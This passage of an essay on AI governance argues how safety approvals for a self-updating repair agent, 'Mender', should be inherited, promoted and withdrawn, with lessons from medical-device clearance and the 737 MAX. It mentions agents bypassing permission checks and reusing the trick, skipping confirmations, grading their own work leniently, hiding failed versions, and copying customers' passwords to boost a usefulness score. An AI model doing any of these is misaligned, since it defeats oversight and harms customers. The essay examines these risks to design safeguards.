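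Some systems change even when nobody releases a new version. An agent might get past a permission check, save the trick as a reusable skill and use it in later jobs. Gong and colleagues point out that a model trained on those jobs may learn the trick too. If Mender keeps a memory between jobs, the bank has to treat that memory as part of the system it approved.

The conditions of use can change too, as they did when engineers reused Ariane 4's software in Ariane 5.

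Small doubts add up over a long lineage. Suppose each of 20 changes is 98 per cent likely to preserve a property. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 preserve it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the company would need to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each change.

If the risks are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent. It is 98 per cent if the changes would all fail together or not at all, and 60 per cent if no two would ever fail together. These figures give the chance that no change removed the property, because a lineage can lose a property and regain it. If the risks are independent, a reliable full test after every fifth change would keep the chance above 90 per cent between tests (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904).

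### Inheritance in AI, medicine and aviation

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for developers, reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must not foresee materially different risks or know of any difference that would increase the risk. The new model also must not score higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases, because a more capable model may do more harm. A line of models that keeps gaining dangerous capabilities therefore can't rely on this rule for long.

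A reference model must have gone through the code's full risk process or have been on the market before the code appeared. The first condition should keep chains of inheritance short. The second is less reassuring because an older model may never have been assessed as thoroughly.

US medical-device rules allow much longer chains. A manufacturer can get clearance by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The older device may itself have been cleared by comparison with an even older one.

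*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one artificial hip through more than five decades and 95 earlier devices. The hip reached patients without a clinical trial, and its maker recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. Each device may have resembled the one before it, but comparing them in this way could not show that the last one was safe.

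Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied devices that had undergone the most serious type of US recall. About 44 per cent of those with traceable predecessors had a predecessor with such a recall. They also found that devices cleared by comparison with a recalled one had more than six times the risk of a serious recall. Part of this may reflect the kind of device, since heart pumps are riskier than bandages regardless of their predecessors. Gong and colleagues similarly argue that failures in several descendants of an AI system don't by themselves prove that the descendants inherited a fault.

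The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a changed part can invalidate old assumptions. US regulators approved it in 2017 by amending the certificate of an aircraft family that dated from the 1960s. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. In the version that entered service, a false reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS, as happened in two crashes that killed 346 people.

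An international review team later recommended that regulators assess how each change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. Similarly, a new deletion tool for Mender may be harmless when tested alone but dangerous once the agent has learned to skip confirmation messages. The three cases suggest comparing each new version with the last one that passed a full evaluation, then testing the complete system whenever its parts could interact in new ways.

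### Who should control a promotion

A system that proposes its own changes could also influence whether they are accepted. Neal (2026), in *SFA-Bench White Paper v1.0*, argues that the system proposing a change should not control the judge, the test conditions, the final approval or the record of versions. This is one author's proposal on an EU discussion site and has no official standing, but each of the four restrictions prevents a different problem.

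*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives some idea of how lenient a system can be when it judges its own work. When AI workers reviewed their own mathematical submissions, they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then reviewed 206 of the accepted records and rejected 20, nearly 10 per cent. The 206 were not a random sample, so the rate for the whole set may differ.

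Even with an honest judge, a system that controlled the test conditions could give itself easier tasks or more time. If it controlled the record, it could hide 98 failed versions and present the 99th as its first attempt. The company would also have trouble restoring an earlier version if it couldn't trust the record of what had changed.

Approval needs separate control because a useful change may still be unacceptable. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) states this principle as "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". Its model of a self-updating agent separates the usefulness score from the evidence that the agent has permission to make the change. Suppose Mender repairs faults faster by copying customers' passwords into its memory. Its usefulness score would rise, but the company should still reject the change.

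Separating the roles on an organisation chart isn't enough if the judge and the approver share Mender's blind spots, or if a human approver has two minutes to read 40 pages of results. Proper separation also takes time, so it makes sense to reserve it for changes that could cause serious harm and let the company automate the rest.

The company also needs to measure what each promotion loses. Suppose Mender 4 passes 970 of 1,000 safety cases and Mender 5 passes 975. Mender 5 may have passed 15 cases that Mender 4 failed, and failed 10 that Mender 4 passed. The company should report those 10 failures separately, rerun them to see which were due to chance, and reject the promotion if Mender 5 repeatably deletes customer records in even one of them.

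Each new version should be compared with the version that earned the status, as well as with the one before it. If the company accepts a "negligible" loss of half a percentage point at each release, the pass rate could fall by ten points over 20 releases. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend tracking safety over the whole series as well as for each update.

### When a status should lapse

A status should lapse, or at least need a new decision, when its evidence no longer fits the system or its use. The most common reason is a **material change**. For Mender, this would include a retrained model, a new tool, wider permissions or a new kind of memory, but not a new colour scheme. The company and the bank should agree on the list beforehand, because the company will be tempted to call a change minor once it has a release date. US regulators can already approve specified changes to AI medical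 devices in advance, along with the tests each change must pass.

A **new use** should end the status only for that use. If the bank approved Mender for its website and a manager starts using it on payment software, the website approval can continue, but Mender has no status for the payment software, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

After a serious incident, a line's status should be suspended before the investigation is complete. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, US regulators told pilots how to respond to the fault but didn't ground the plane. The second crash came less than five months later. Grounding the plane over a false alarm would have been expensive for airlines, but leaving it in service could mean losing another aircraft full of passengers.

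A **discredited evaluator** no longer gives a reason to trust the system, even though the system itself hasn't changed. If the bank learns that Mender's judge passed a third of faulty repairs, it should suspend unchecked use until someone grades a sample again. Mender 5 may still deserve its rank above Mender 4, since a faulty judge can rank two versions correctly, as happened despite the errors in FrontierMath.

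A lapse may also affect later versions. OpenAI's sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used, so the company withdrew all three. It could do this because it knew which manuscripts depended on which. But *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* notes that a rejected dependency doesn't prove that every later result is false. Later versions should therefore keep any status they earned through their own tests, but lose the benefit of the inherited evidence until somebody has checked them.

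Removing the original fault may not be enough. If Mender 3 learned an unsafe shortcut and the company used its repairs to train Mender 4, deleting Mender 3 leaves the shortcut in Mender 4. Chen, Feng and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair descendants like Mender 4, or on whether a repair lasts once the system starts adapting again. They also point out that one successful attack proves a weakness, but proof of recovery has to cover every place where the fault could reappear.

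People may miss any of these events, so a status should also have an expiry date. The bank could approve Mender 5 for payment software for six months and require the company to report every material change and known deletion in that time. If the company fails to report one, the bank should withdraw the approval even if the change proves harmless, because it can no longer trust the record it would use for its next decision.
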